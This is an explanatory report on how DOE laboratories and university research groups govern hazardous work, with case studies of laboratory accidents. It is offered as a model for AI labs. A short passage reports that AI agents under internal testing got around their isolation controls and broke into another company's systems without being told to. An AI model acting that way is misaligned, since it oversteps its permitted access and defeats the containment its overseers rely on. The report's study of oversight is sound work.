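# Safety management in national laboratories and research universities as a model for AI labs

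## How hazardous research is governed, and why AI labs are compared with it

Scientists at national laboratories and research universities work with plutonium, explosives, toxic chemicals and dangerous viruses, often in experiments whose results nobody can predict. Since the Second World War, their institutions have developed ways to do this work at a tolerable risk. Staff analyse the hazards before an experiment starts, committees review the riskier proposals, outsiders check a facility before it restarts, and one named scientist is responsible for the group's work. The institutions also require a written report when something goes wrong.

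AI labs, the companies that train and study the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have a related problem. Their models can do damage during development, before customers use them, and some did in 2026. Proposals for managing that risk often borrow from banking or nuclear power. They could also borrow from hazardous research, which seems a closer match because AI labs are themselves research organisations.

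### Why fixed procedures fall short in research

A factory can make a dangerous process fairly safe by writing down the right procedure and holding everyone to it. This works because the process repeats, so what engineers learn from studying once how it fails still applies to later batches.

Research offers much less repetition. A chemist may run a reaction a few times, change the solvent, then make eight times as much because the early results looked good. The larger batch is harder to cool. It gives off eight times the heat, but a flask of the same shape has only four times the wall area, so each square centimetre of glass has to shed twice as much heat. Even if the procedure was safe for the small batch, a student who follows it exactly with the large one could cause an explosion.

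The outcome of research is also unknown, sometimes completely. A hazard analysis lists the ways a task could go wrong, and for a compound that nobody has made before, part of the list is guesswork. Chemists were slow to develop methods for this. After an explosion at Texas Tech University, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that safety plans did not always cover physical hazards and that there was no comprehensive guidance on evaluating hazards in research laboratories (Jeskie, 2013, *Introducing the ACS Publication "Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories"*). The American Chemical Society produced *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* to try to fill this gap, and the guide takes account of what it calls "the variable nature of research".

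Institutions must also decide who judges the risk of an experiment. A postdoctoral researcher three years into a project may understand her material better than anyone else, and the safety officer can do little more than ask her about it. But she also needs the result, for a paper, a grant or her next job. That need can affect her judgment even if she is not reckless, once she has grown used to the risk. If the institution takes the decision away from her, though, the decision goes to someone who understands the hazard less well.

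Research institutions have mostly responded by standardising how people assess new work, rather than the work itself. US biology laboratories use a federal manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). As *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* summarises it, staff assess the organism and then the procedures they plan to use on it, choose a level of containment, consult an outside expert, check that the people involved have the skill, and keep reviewing all of this as the work goes on. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has a more general process for all its sites, called Integrated Safety Management. DOE's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) describes it as a cycle of defining the work, analysing its hazards, setting controls, working within them and learning from the result. Both processes still depend on someone noticing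 when an experiment has changed from the one that people assessed.

### The DOE laboratory and its operating contractor

DOE owns 17 national laboratories and runs only one with its own employees. It hires contractors, which may be companies, universities or consortia, to run the other 16. For example, Iowa State University runs Ames Laboratory, Stanford runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle runs Oak Ridge.

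The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. According to *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, from the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science, its original purpose was to recruit leading scientific and technical talent and win the war. Congress kept it in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry". The government sets the research goals and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and public money, while the contractor hires the scientists and runs the laboratory day to day. An early statement of principle in DOE's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* requires the contractor to "exercise its initiative and ingenuity" as far as the law allows, so DOE was paying for the contractor's judgment and would have wasted money by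 dictating every step.

DOE controls the contractor mainly through the contract. Its directives (orders and policies) bind a laboratory once DOE has written them into the contract. DOE also grades the contractor on a report card every year. Many contracts run for five years at first and let the contractor earn more years; the one for Argonne, near Chicago, offered up to fifteen. A contractor can stay for decades. Stanford has held the SLAC contract since 1962, and DOE had never put it out to competition when the Office of Science compiled its list.

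DOE is both the customer for the laboratories' research and the regulator of its safety. Berkeley Lab, which the University of California runs, tells its division directors that DOE is "both landlord and regulator" and that the national laboratories regulate themselves in many areas of safety. It adds that requirements can come from many sources, with no clear way to resolve conflicts between them. At defense nuclear sites, an independent federal body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, also monitors safety and publishes its advice, but it cannot compel anyone to act.

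Several people can stop work at a DOE laboratory. The federal worker safety rule for DOE sites lets a worker stop a task on finding a serious hazard. The contractor's managers, who authorise the work, can withdraw that authorisation, and the laboratory director can close a building or the whole site. DOE can also stop work through the contract. An archived procedure, the DOE Office of Science's *Management System*, puts "stop work" first among the tools for holding a contractor to account, ahead of milder ones such as narrowing the scope of work or approving fewer things in advance. The contract for Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, has a clause headed "Stop Work and Shutdown Authority" in addition to the ordinary stop-work clause from federal purchasing rules.

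### The university research group and the biosafety committee

A university research group is much smaller and has far fewer people above it. The principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, wins the grants, hires the staff, chooses the experiments and is responsible for their safety. Students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the bench work and leave after a few years, taking what they have learned with them. The university owns the building and has a safety office that trains people and inspects rooms.

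The principal investigator (PI) can stop an experiment immediately. Only some universities let the safety office close a laboratory over the PI's objection, and an inspector who visits once a year will probably not be there when an experiment needs to be stopped. A student can refuse a task, but their degree and letters of recommendation depend on the PI. For most chemistry and physics experiments, nobody outside the group reviews the plan beforehand.

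An institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which is local but includes some members from outside the institution, reviews research involving recombinant or synthetic genetic material (roughly, DNA or RNA that someone has altered or made). It follows guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A PI describes the planned experiment and the proposed containment, and for the riskier classes of work must wait for the committee's approval before starting. The committee's strongest power is therefore to keep work from starting. Once work is under way, the committee depends heavily on what the PI reports, although NIH can suspend funding to an institution that breaks the guidelines.

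The government, rather than local institutions, makes the decision on a few kinds of experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the current US policy, which bars federal support for defined classes of dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious.

### What an AI lab does that resembles this work

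A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves by some measure. In reinforcement learning, an important later stage, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers choose the tasks and rewards, but they do not directly choose the resulting abilities and habits and have to discover them by testing. Many of the tests now involve agents, which are models that can run code, use tools and work for hours without a person directing each step. Developers try to confine these agents in isolated computing environments, much as virologists handle viruses in sealed cabinets.

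The OpenAI policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

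A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI wrote that safety cases for AI would be difficult to bring up to the standard of aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is similar to the chemist's problem with the larger flask. The claim is convenient for a developer, since it lowers the standard of evidence others can expect, but it is probably true. Tests on last year's model provide some evidence about this year's, but less than tests on one aircraft provide about the next one off the production line.

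AI labs also resemble hazardous research laboratories in what happens between training and release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, to speed up AI research, and think some may never reach the public. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Toh called on lawmakers to ensure that safeguards cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

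METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that the usual approach to product safety comes too late for powerful AI models. Testing before sale suits cars because they mainly endanger their buyers and other people on the road. A powerful model can cause harm before release, because thieves can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it can pursue goals its developers never intended. METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can switch off a service, but someone may still steal the trained model, even if nobody trains it any further. Stored virus samples can likewise be stolen. METR therefore wanted AI labs to take strong security measures early, as society already requires of people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology.

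Stix and colleagues looked at a wider set of industries, including reactor research, experimental aircraft and new drugs. They focused most on biological agents and toxins, new chemical substances and new pesticides, arguing that harm from these is most like harm from AI in how fast and far it spreads and how hard it is to reverse. Both arguments are good reasons to move safety work to an earlier stage, but neither shows that a laboratory's methods would work on a language model. Showing that requires evidence about how well those methods work in laboratories.

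Not all scientists in the older fields welcome the comparison. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, retold the year's AI incidents as a satire about leaking viruses. A virologist herself, she complained that her field answers to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies report repeated breaches and carry on. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likened the warnings about superintelligent AI to the dispute over gain-of-function experiments, and asked whether the warnings were overblown.

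Rasmussen has a point about who is in charge. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the framework's "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. But everyone who recommends, makes or oversees these decisions belongs to OpenAI, with no outside overseer like DOE, or even outside members like those on a biosafety committee.

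### Banks and nuclear utilities

A bank separates the staff who take financial risks from the risk managers who set limits on them and the auditors who check both. Government examiners can inspect its books and order it to change its practices.

A nuclear utility runs a plant with an approved design and follows detailed written procedures. Its licence restricts what it may change without permission. Government inspectors work at the site full time, and the industry's association sends experienced staff from other plants to review how well the plant operates.

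### Five questions for comparing the arrangements

Safety systems differ in how people use them, even though nearly all look sensible on paper. Five questions help to identify these differences.

1. Does the arrangement catch hazards nobody listed? Any competent review finds the familiar ones. The revealing cases are accidents, or near misses, whose cause was missing from the analysis that people had done beforehand, and it matters whether someone noticed the warning signs in time or the system merely recorded the damage.

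2. Who can stop the work? Formal authority is only part of the answer. A rule may give the power to everyone in the room while only the most senior person can use it without paying for it later. A stop can also be too blunt, if the only available halt is one that shuts down hundreds of harmless projects along with the dangerous one.

3. Do failures become known outside? Serious accidents are rare at any single laboratory, so a group that learns only from its own will learn slowly. Outsiders also need the information to judge whether the insiders are doing their job. METR asked AI labs to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for handling them, and to protect whistleblowers, because a company's word that it follows its own policy is weak assurance.

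4. Does it hold under schedule pressure? DOE's principles give protection of workers and the public priority over getting the work done, which is easy to accept in a month with no deadline. AI labs have rivals, and the price of caution can be high: OpenAI said that its tighter security in the summer of 2026 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

5. Do researchers follow it? *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, an essay about AI labs, raises the possibility that staff will pay lip service to a safety process and then get around it, or quit for an employer with fewer restrictions. Completed forms are poor evidence either way, because someone who skips a step can still sign for it. It takes an observer at the bench, or a candid interview, to find out.

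## Integrated Safety Management at the US Department of Energy

In 1996, DOE adopted Integrated Safety Management (ISM), its process for planning hazardous work, after its nuclear weapons sites had operated for decades with little outside scrutiny.

### How separate safety rules became one system

The early weapons sites were secret and mostly remote. According to *Integrated Safety Management* (DiNunno, 1997), the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, concentrated on security and on keeping radioactive material away from the public. Workers and the environment depended mostly on the good practices that contractors brought with them. DuPont, for example, which ran the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, already routinely identified the equipment that mattered most for safety and the limits it had to stay within. But in 1974 the Labor Department left worker safety at these sites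 to the agency that owned them, and weapons production left behind radioactive waste and contaminated land. Congress created the Board as an outside reviewer, and it began work in 1989.

By then DOE also had too many safety rules. Congress had passed separate laws on air, water, toxic substances and waste, mostly in the 1970s, and officials ran a separate programme for each. DOE had thousands of requirements and guidelines, and contractors had to work out which applied to them.

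Planning had also been divided between engineers, who designed the work, and other specialists, who assessed its effects on safety and the environment. DiNunno, a member of the Board, thought this one of the most regressive changes of the 1970s. He explained that officials had made it because people devoted to the mission had often planned their work without adequate protection. ISM returns responsibility for safety to the people who want the work done, who may be tempted to do the same. The system relies on them because they know the work best, and it guards against this temptation by having DOE approve their arrangements.

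The Board first tried to bring order in 1990, when it asked DOE to identify the standards that applied at its nuclear facilities and to check whether contractors met them. DOE then required contractors to justify in writing each requirement they considered irrelevant, which the Board later said took more effort than it was worth. In October 1995 the Board replaced this approach with Recommendation 95-2, which asked DOE to build safety controls, graded by risk, into the planning of every major hazardous activity at defense nuclear sites.

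DOE accepted the recommendation in part in January 1996 (Department of Energy, *Recommendation 95-2, Integrated Safety Management*) and had a plan ready by April. DOE's *Plan for the Development and Implementation of Integrated Safety Management* (1996) extended the approach to all the department's work and set the objective "do work safely". One aim was to shift attention from "paper requirements" to planning the work and analysing its hazards.

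### The five core functions

The Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) keeps the five functions of the ISM cycle almost exactly as they were in 1996. The best source of evidence on how they worked in practice is the Board's technical report 36, *Integrated Safety Management* (Matthews, DiNunno and colleagues, 2005), which is based on visits to seven weapons sites. The Board sent it to DOE in January 2006.

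To define the scope of work, managers turn a mission into tasks, decide which come first, and give each task people and money. They also need to set the limits of each task, because a hazard analysis covers only the work its writers had in mind. All seven sites planned their work formally, but the senior managers who set the goals did not always know the working conditions at the bench. Matthews and colleagues warned that this could push workers to take shortcuts.

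To analyse the hazards, the people planning a task identify what could cause harm, how it could happen and how serious it would be. Some sites used software for this, and staff who misapplied its screening questions put jobs in the wrong class. One person told the reviewers that the software could let people suspend rational thought. More than 40 percent of the reports in DOE's incident database involved poor hazard analysis or poor controls.

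To develop and implement controls, planners choose the standards that apply and the precautions to take, and define a "safety envelope", the set of conditions within which the analysis holds. DOE prefers to remove the hazard through design, then to use engineered safeguards, then rules, and last protective clothing. Controls at nuclear facilities were generally well defined, but those for individual tasks were looser, especially in research. Some workers wrongly assumed that the building's safety systems would protect them from the hazards of their own experiments.

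The next step is to perform the work within the controls. Someone confirms that everything is ready, a manager authorises the job, and the workers stay inside the limits. A production plant can do this by having one person read out each step while another carries it out. Researchers need more freedom, so Matthews and colleagues wanted research procedures to set boundaries instead. A chemist who reached a boundary would have to stop and analyse the hazards again before continuing. This would catch the scaled-up reaction in the larger flask if the procedure limited quantity.

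In the "provide feedback and improve" function, workers and managers report what went wrong or nearly did, and use those reports to plan the next job better. DOE circulated bulletins of lessons learned, but the reviewers judged this function ineffective. They warned DOE to watch for workers who hid injuries for fear of retaliation, and for managers who played down incidents to protect their performance payments.

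### The seven guiding principles

Most of the principles are duties of line managers, the people in the chain of command over the work, from the Secretary of Energy down to a laboratory supervisor. Safety specialists advise these managers but are outside that chain.

1. Line management responsibility for safety: the manager who directs a job is responsible for protecting people from it, and cannot hand that duty to the safety office. The sites had not fully absorbed this by 2005. Asked who the line managers were, some people named whoever carried out the work, others named everyone above the operators, and one answer was that line managers follow the money.

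2. Clear roles and responsibilities: managers must establish who has authority over what. This is hardest where organisations meet, for example when a visiting research team works in a building that someone else runs, and the reviewers often found confusion at such boundaries.

3. Competence commensurate with responsibilities: a manager must give work to people with the knowledge and experience to do it safely. Managers who make safety decisions must also know the operation well enough to judge it themselves.

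4. Balanced priorities: safety must get its share of money, staff and time. The policy makes protection "a priority", which is weaker than making it the first priority. Matthews and colleagues found that managers delayed safety upgrades to meet programme deadlines, and that contracts generally paid rewards for reaching milestones.

5. Identification of safety standards and requirements: before work starts, the manager has its hazards evaluated and agrees on the standards that it must meet.

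6. Hazard controls tailored to the work: precautions have to fit the particular job. A manager can get this wrong by copying the controls from a different experiment, or by burying a harmless task in procedure.

7. Operations authorization: managers and DOE agree beforehand on the conditions for starting the work and for carrying on with it. Nobody should begin until those conditions are in place.

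Matthews and colleagues connected the principles to the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active and latent errors. An active error is a mistake by the person doing the work, such as opening the wrong valve, and has an immediate effect. A latent error is a mistake by a manager, designer or safety analyst, such as writing a procedure that nobody can follow, and may go unnoticed for years. The five functions mainly prevent active errors, while the principles should prevent latent ones. The reviewers found that sites often held operators and line managers accountable for active errors, but they found no process for holding accountable the people who wrote an unworkable procedure or left safety out of a budget.

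### The same cycle for a site, a building and a task

DOE and the contractor's senior managers apply ISM to a whole site when they choose its missions, budget and standards. Building managers apply it to accidents that could involve the whole building, such as a fire that releases plutonium, and write the safety basis for DOE to approve. Scientists, technicians and their supervisors then go through the five functions for each task. Each task should stay within the limits set for the building, and the building should meet the site's standards.

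The effort at each step depends on the hazard. DOE argued in its 1996 plan that applying high-hazard standards to low-hazard facilities cost a lot and added little. It therefore allowed contractors to authorise some low-hazard operations themselves, and reserved its own readiness reviews for more dangerous ones. Nuclear facilities are formally ranked, with Hazard Category 2 for those where an accident could have serious consequences across the site and Category 3 for those where the serious consequences would be only close by. The federal nuclear safety rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a safety basis only for facilities in Categories 1 to 3.

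Grading for individual tasks is less formal. A low-hazard task may need only trained people and a competent supervisor. For a medium-hazard task, managers may add a written procedure and a hazard analysis specific to the job. The most dangerous work can require engineered safeguards, rehearsal on a mock-up and limits from the building's safety basis.

This avoids much unnecessary paperwork, but someone has to rate the hazard before the experiment reveals it. Matthews and colleagues knew of several research accidents in which stricter controls would have prevented injuries. In one recent case, two researchers were hurt while trying a new method of chemical synthesis.

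DOE makes ISM's principles and functions binding on contractors through a standard contract clause, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000). DOE's purchasing rules, under *Contract clauses*, prescribe it for contractors that run government-owned or government-leased sites large enough to support their own safety services. The contractor must write a description of its safety management system, including how it will measure whether the system works, and submit it to DOE for approval. It must also update its safety objectives each year and put similar terms into subcontracts for complex or hazardous work on site.

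The clause also lets DOE's contracting officer stop work if the contractor fails to correct a breach or causes substantial harm or imminent danger. The contractor gets no extra time or money for the delay. Since a stop-work order can cover work "in whole or in part", DOE could halt one dangerous experiment and leave the rest of the laboratory running. But a contracting officer will usually hear of a problem later than the people working at the bench.

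### Why the laboratories did worse than the production plants

Matthews and colleagues ranked the seven sites and found ISM significantly more effective at the production plants than at the laboratories. They spent only two days at each site, typically interviewing five managers and watching three operations, so the ranking depends heavily on their judgment. But other reviews supported their view of the main weakness. The Board had examined five sites in 2003 and 2004 and found deficiencies in planning, hazard analysis, controls and feedback. DOE's own evaluators had also asked for better controls and feedback.

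Most of the failures occurred at the task level, particularly in research and non-routine work. The production plants had one or two customers, a steady pace and familiar hazards, while the laboratories had many customers and frequently changing work. Laboratory staff were also proud of their intellectual freedom, and many scientists trusted their own expertise more than a written process. There was little trust between the laboratories and DOE's local offices, and laboratory staff saw oversight as a burden.

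At some sites, workers and line managers described ISM as a top-down, process-heavy programme. In their view, DOE set the expectations, senior managers who did not know the facilities designed the process, and line managers had to make it work. The reviewers partly agreed. They found researchers and workers operating outside the limits for their tasks, and said this happened because the people making decisions at the top did not fully understand the work and because people were rewarded for getting it done. At Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, the new hazard paperwork did not give workers an explicit understanding of the hazards.

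A problem at the plants supports the scientists' complaints. At Pantex in Texas, where technicians assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, compliance with procedures was rigorous, yet some operators could not name the hazards of their work or the controls that protected them. The plant relied on technicians to stop work as the last line of defence, and they had avoided potential accidents by doing so. The reviewers worried that an operator who knew only the steps might react badly to a situation the procedure did not cover. Such situations are much more common in research.

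Researchers at Savannah River had developed their own process for controlling experiments and regarded it as theirs. Matthews and colleagues considered it particularly effective. This evidence comes from one short visit to one site, but it fits their main recommendation that ISM should start from the hazards and belong to the people who do the work. They also wanted managers to spend far more time where the work happens.

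### DOE's attempt to revive ISM

DOE had conceded much of this before the Board's report. In 2004 the Board had issued another recommendation, on the oversight of complex, high-hazard organisations, and DOE used its response to relaunch ISM. Carne (2005), in *Reinvigorating Integrated Safety Management (ISM)*, circulated the relevant parts of DOE's plan to its senior managers. In them, DOE explained that it was relaunching ISM because sites had applied it incompletely and inconsistently, and because attention to it had waned.

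The plan focused on task planning, learning from experience and getting DOE's own offices to apply ISM to themselves. Each programme and site office had to appoint a senior manager as its "ISM champion". Offices with nuclear facilities had until March 2006 to write down how their system worked. By the end of February that year, according to DOE correspondence, the weapons site offices had drawn up plans to improve task-level work.

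DOE also added four principles from research on high-reliability organisations, which have very few serious accidents despite running dangerous operations such as flying aircraft from a carrier. The principles cover each person's responsibility for safety, operational excellence, oversight, and learning as an organisation. DOE wanted managers to aim for more than compliance. According to Carne, leaders were expected to visit the workplace, welcome awkward questions and not discipline people for reporting their errors.

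These are sensible aims, but they are harder to write into a contract or check in an audit than a written hazard analysis. DOE put its new expectations into a manual, which it replaced in 2011 with a shorter order, *DOE O 450.2, Integrated Safety Management* (Weitzman, 2011). The policy issued the same day lists only the original seven principles, though its paragraph on safety culture covers some of the new expectations and tells organisations to let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The Board had closed Recommendation 95-2 in November 2006, ten months after sending DOE the critical report.

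### Did ISM reduce injuries?

The rate of injuries causing lost workdays fell by more than half across DOE over about 12 years to 2004, and deaths also declined. Matthews and colleagues, who presented these figures, gave good reasons to doubt that they are evidence for ISM. The injury rate before 1990 had been nearly 50 percent lower than in the early 1990s, so part of the later fall could come from a change in how sites counted injuries. The numbers of serious accident investigations, operational emergencies and enforcement actions had not fallen.

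The timing is also awkward. The decline began before DOE adopted ISM, and injury rates were falling across US industry in the same period.

Comparing the sites' injury and accident records is not much help in judging ISM either. Livermore had adopted the basics of ISM only shortly before the 2005 review, yet its injury rate had improved steadily since 1990. At Sandia, the weapons engineering laboratory, ISM "has not taken root", in the reviewers' words, but injuries were declining there too. Los Alamos, a leader in ISM in the mid-1990s, had 12 serious accident investigations in 15 years, compared with four at Livermore and one at Sandia. But Los Alamos also did more varied and dangerous work, so its record doesn't show that ISM failed there.

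DOE's evaluators reported in 2003 and 2004 that sites with mature ISM systems had lower injury rates. This is the best statistical evidence for ISM, but good management could explain both the mature systems and the lower rates. The tritium operation at Savannah River, probably the best example of ISM in the weapons complex according to Matthews and colleagues, had low injury rates throughout the period. It had also inherited a strong safety culture from DuPont, long before ISM existed.

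Even a reliable drop in injuries would be little evidence that the worst accidents had become less likely. Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and a laboratory could prevent many of them without reducing its risk of releasing plutonium.

There is stronger evidence that ISM changed how people worked. Before ISM, much of the planning was informal, knowledge of hazards came from experience, and individuals often controlled their own work, especially at the laboratories. By 2005, all seven sites held briefings before jobs, and line managers commonly authorised hazardous work. These changes probably prevented some accidents, though nobody has measured how many. Matthews and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear" whether the sites were safer, and asked DOE to develop a way to evaluate ISM's effectiveness.

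### What is in force in late 2026

The 2011 policy, with minor changes made in January 2018, still appears to be current. It sets DOE a goal of zero accidents, injuries and violations. The accompanying order, the Department of Energy's *Integrated Safety Management* (2011), last received a minor change in January 2017. It requires DOE's offices to describe how they and their contractors carry out ISM, and forbids them to delegate DOE's ultimate responsibility for protection to contractors. The order leaves the contractors' own duties to the contract clause, whose text dates from December 2000 and was still in the purchasing rules in August 2026.

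Integrated safety management (ISM) outlasted DOE's large revision of its directives in 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) says DOE had revised or cancelled about 58 directives by mid-August, and tells staff that the commitment to ISM stands. The list of directives in the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, changed extensively on 18 August, but Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* still includes the 2017 version of the ISM order.

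## The burst vial at Oak Ridge: hazard analysis when the outcome is unknown

On 4 August 2025, a glass vial burst inside a fume hood at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and contaminated five workers with promethium-147, a radioactive metal. DOE's Office of Enforcement, which investigates breaches of the department's safety rules, described the accident in a letter dated 20 November 2026 to UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory. The safety summary for the work did not list the hazard, pressure in a closed container, even though it was an ordinary one.

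### From open beakers to a sealed vial

Oak Ridge National Laboratory recovers promethium-147 from the waste of plutonium production. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Energy Department Flags Hazard and Training Concerns After Promethium Vial Bursts* (2026), two workers were running the recovery process next to the hood. The vial that burst held strong nitric acid (8 moles per litre), about 200 millicuries of promethium, immersion oil and leftover ligands (molecules that bind to metals).

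A staff member at the hood had contamination on the neck, head and face. Three workers farther away had it on the soles of their shoes, so it had probably spread across the floor. The highest reading was about 22.7 million disintegrations a minute on 100 square centimetres, roughly the area of a palm. The vial held 200 millicuries of promethium, which weighed about a fifth of a milligram and produced about 440 billion disintegrations a minute. About a twenty-thousandth of that amount would produce the highest reading.

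Staff had previously done this work in open beakers. Nitric acid attacks organic substances such as oil, and the reaction can give off gas. The gas drifts from an open beaker into the hood's exhaust but builds up in a sealed vial, where a small amount can raise the pressure substantially. One millilitre of this acid contains 8 millimoles of nitric acid, and if a tenth of that became gas in a vial with 10 millilitres of empty space, the pressure would rise by about two atmospheres. Gas from the acid and the oil is therefore a likely cause of the burst. The change to a vial may have looked like a precaution, because a small closed container is harder to spill.

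### The task under the five functions

ISM begins with the scope of the work, and the new container changed that scope. Nobody recognised that the change mattered for safety, so it did not trigger an Activity-Based Hazard Analysis, the laboratory's study of what could go wrong in a particular task. UT-Battelle's safety summary for the work did not list gas generation or a ruptured vial as a credible hazard.

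The choice of controls followed from that. A fume hood draws vapour away from the worker, but its front is open for the worker's arms, so it can't be relied on to stop liquid from a bursting vial. A vented cap would have let the gas out, and a shield might have protected the person at the hood. Both are cheap, but a planner has to expect pressure before choosing either.

The task had no formal procedure or training of its own, so the workers had no written limit they could have used to recognise that they had left the conditions someone had analysed. The procedure would have had to mention the container, since a limit on quantity alone might not have helped if the vial held less than the beakers did.

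The feedback function should have supplied the warnings that existed elsewhere. An ampoule shattered at NIST, the US standards agency, and spread americium-241, another radioactive metal, and DOE sent specialists to help (NIST, 2017). *Over-Pressurized Drum Event Involving Reactive Materials and Flammable Gases in Radioactive Waste* (Department of Energy, 2019) is the alert the department sent out after waste drums over-pressurised at its Idaho site in April 2018. Neither case closely matched a vial of acid and oil, but someone who knew of them had good reason to ask whether a closed container of radioactive material might burst. The accident at Oak Ridge was therefore foreseeable, but the planners had failed to connect a known hazard with this task.

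### Analysing a single experiment

In an activity-level hazard analysis, the planner usually divides a task into steps and lists the hazards of each step and their controls. The method suits familiar steps, but with unfamiliar ones a planner can be tempted to leave the difficult part to the people doing the experiment.

In June 2023, two workers at a laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, run by the contractor for the Nevada National Security Sites, detonated an explosive inside a clear plastic containment box. They had let hydrogen flow into the box for about two minutes at up to 10 litres a minute. The combined pressure from the hydrogen and the explosive exceeded the box's rating and destroyed it. The workers were in a protected control room about 31 feet away and were unhurt. The Department of Energy (2025) found that the job hazard analysis had told workers to discuss the use of flammable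 gases but had not analysed hydrogen or set controls for it. The facility manager learned of the accident nine months later. The contractor then paused operations and brought subject specialists into the approval of experimental procedures.

A what-if review, one of the methods in the American Chemical Society's guide, is a more open-ended way to look for hazards. A few people go through the experiment together and ask what would happen if, for example, the cooling failed or someone added the ingredients in the wrong order. At Oak Ridge, the useful question would have been "what if this gives off gas with the cap on?" The method is practical for new work because it needs no statistics on past failures. Its success depends heavily on who attends. Colleagues who have done the same procedure for years are likely to overlook the same things, so a chemist from another group may be more useful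 than a third member of the team.

In worst-case bounding, the analyst works out the most harm that the materials and energy present could do, without trying to predict the outcome, and checks that the controls would withstand it. In Santa Barbara, the workers could have put about 20 litres of hydrogen in the box. Burning all of it would release roughly 200 kilojoules, as much energy as about 50 grams of TNT. A gas fire usually releases its energy more slowly than TNT, so the comparison overstates the blast, but it would have shown at once that the box needed a new assessment. EFCOG, an association of DOE's contractors, applies similar reasoning to buildings with little radioactive material, making the analysis more rigorous as the potential "unmitigated consequences" (the harm if no control worked) grow.

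Limits on quantity and energy keep an experiment within its bound. A manager may allow no more than a gram of a new explosive, or cap the voltage or gas pressure. A worker can check such a limit without understanding every way the experiment could fail. However, some effects appear only at a larger scale, so these limits can prevent researchers from observing them.

A hold point is a place in the plan where work stops until someone has checked a result. The Oak Ridge team could have mixed a tiny, non-radioactive sample in a vented vial, measured the gas, and only then decided whether to seal the real sample. Hold points let researchers learn about an unfamiliar hazard in small steps. They give less protection against a reaction that starts days after the check, or one that becomes violent only above a certain amount of material.

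### Hazard categories and inventory thresholds

The Department of Energy (DOE) decides how much analysis to require for a whole nuclear facility mainly by the amount of radioactive material inside. Its *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sets out the scheme. Doses are in rem, and DOE normally limits a worker to 5 rem a year.

| Hazard category | Harm an accident could do | What puts a facility in it |
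|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant harm outside the site | A reactor of 20 megawatts or more, or a decision by DOE |
| 2 | Significant harm across the site | Enough material to give someone just under 300 metres away 1 rem, or a possible nuclear chain reaction |
| 3 | Significant harm close by | Enough material to give someone 30 metres away 10 rem |
| Below 3 | Less than any of these | A smaller amount of material |

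Each radioactive isotope has its own threshold. For a dose from breathing, the calculation is in essence:

threshold = dose limit ÷ (fraction released × dilution factor × breathing rate × dose per unit inhaled)

The dilution factor is the concentration in the air a person breathes divided by the rate of release. DOE sets it at 0.072 seconds per cubic metre for the person at 30 metres and 0.0001 for the person near 300 metres, so the concentration is 720 times as high for the nearer person. For Category 3, analysts also calculate the dose by other routes, five in all, and use the route that gives the lowest threshold.

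For a building with several isotopes, the analyst divides the amount of each isotope by its threshold and adds up the results. A laboratory with 60 percent of the Category 3 threshold for one isotope and 50 percent for another has a sum of 1.1, which puts it in Category 3 even though neither isotope would alone. This first calculation uses the largest inventory the building will hold. A later, more detailed one can account for the material's form and how easily it would disperse.

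Facilities below Category 3 do not need a safety basis, so a contractor can save a lot of work by staying under the threshold. DOE has sometimes penalised mistakes in categorisation. In its *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005), it proposed a fine of $110,000 against UT-Battelle after an investigation of two categorisation events in 2004.

The method is also in dispute. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected to a version used by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. They considered its assumptions about how the lungs absorb material too lenient, and warned that a facility placed in too low a category might lack controls it needed. According to DOE, the Board recommended in January 2021, when DOE allowed three different methods, that the department stop using NNSA's version.

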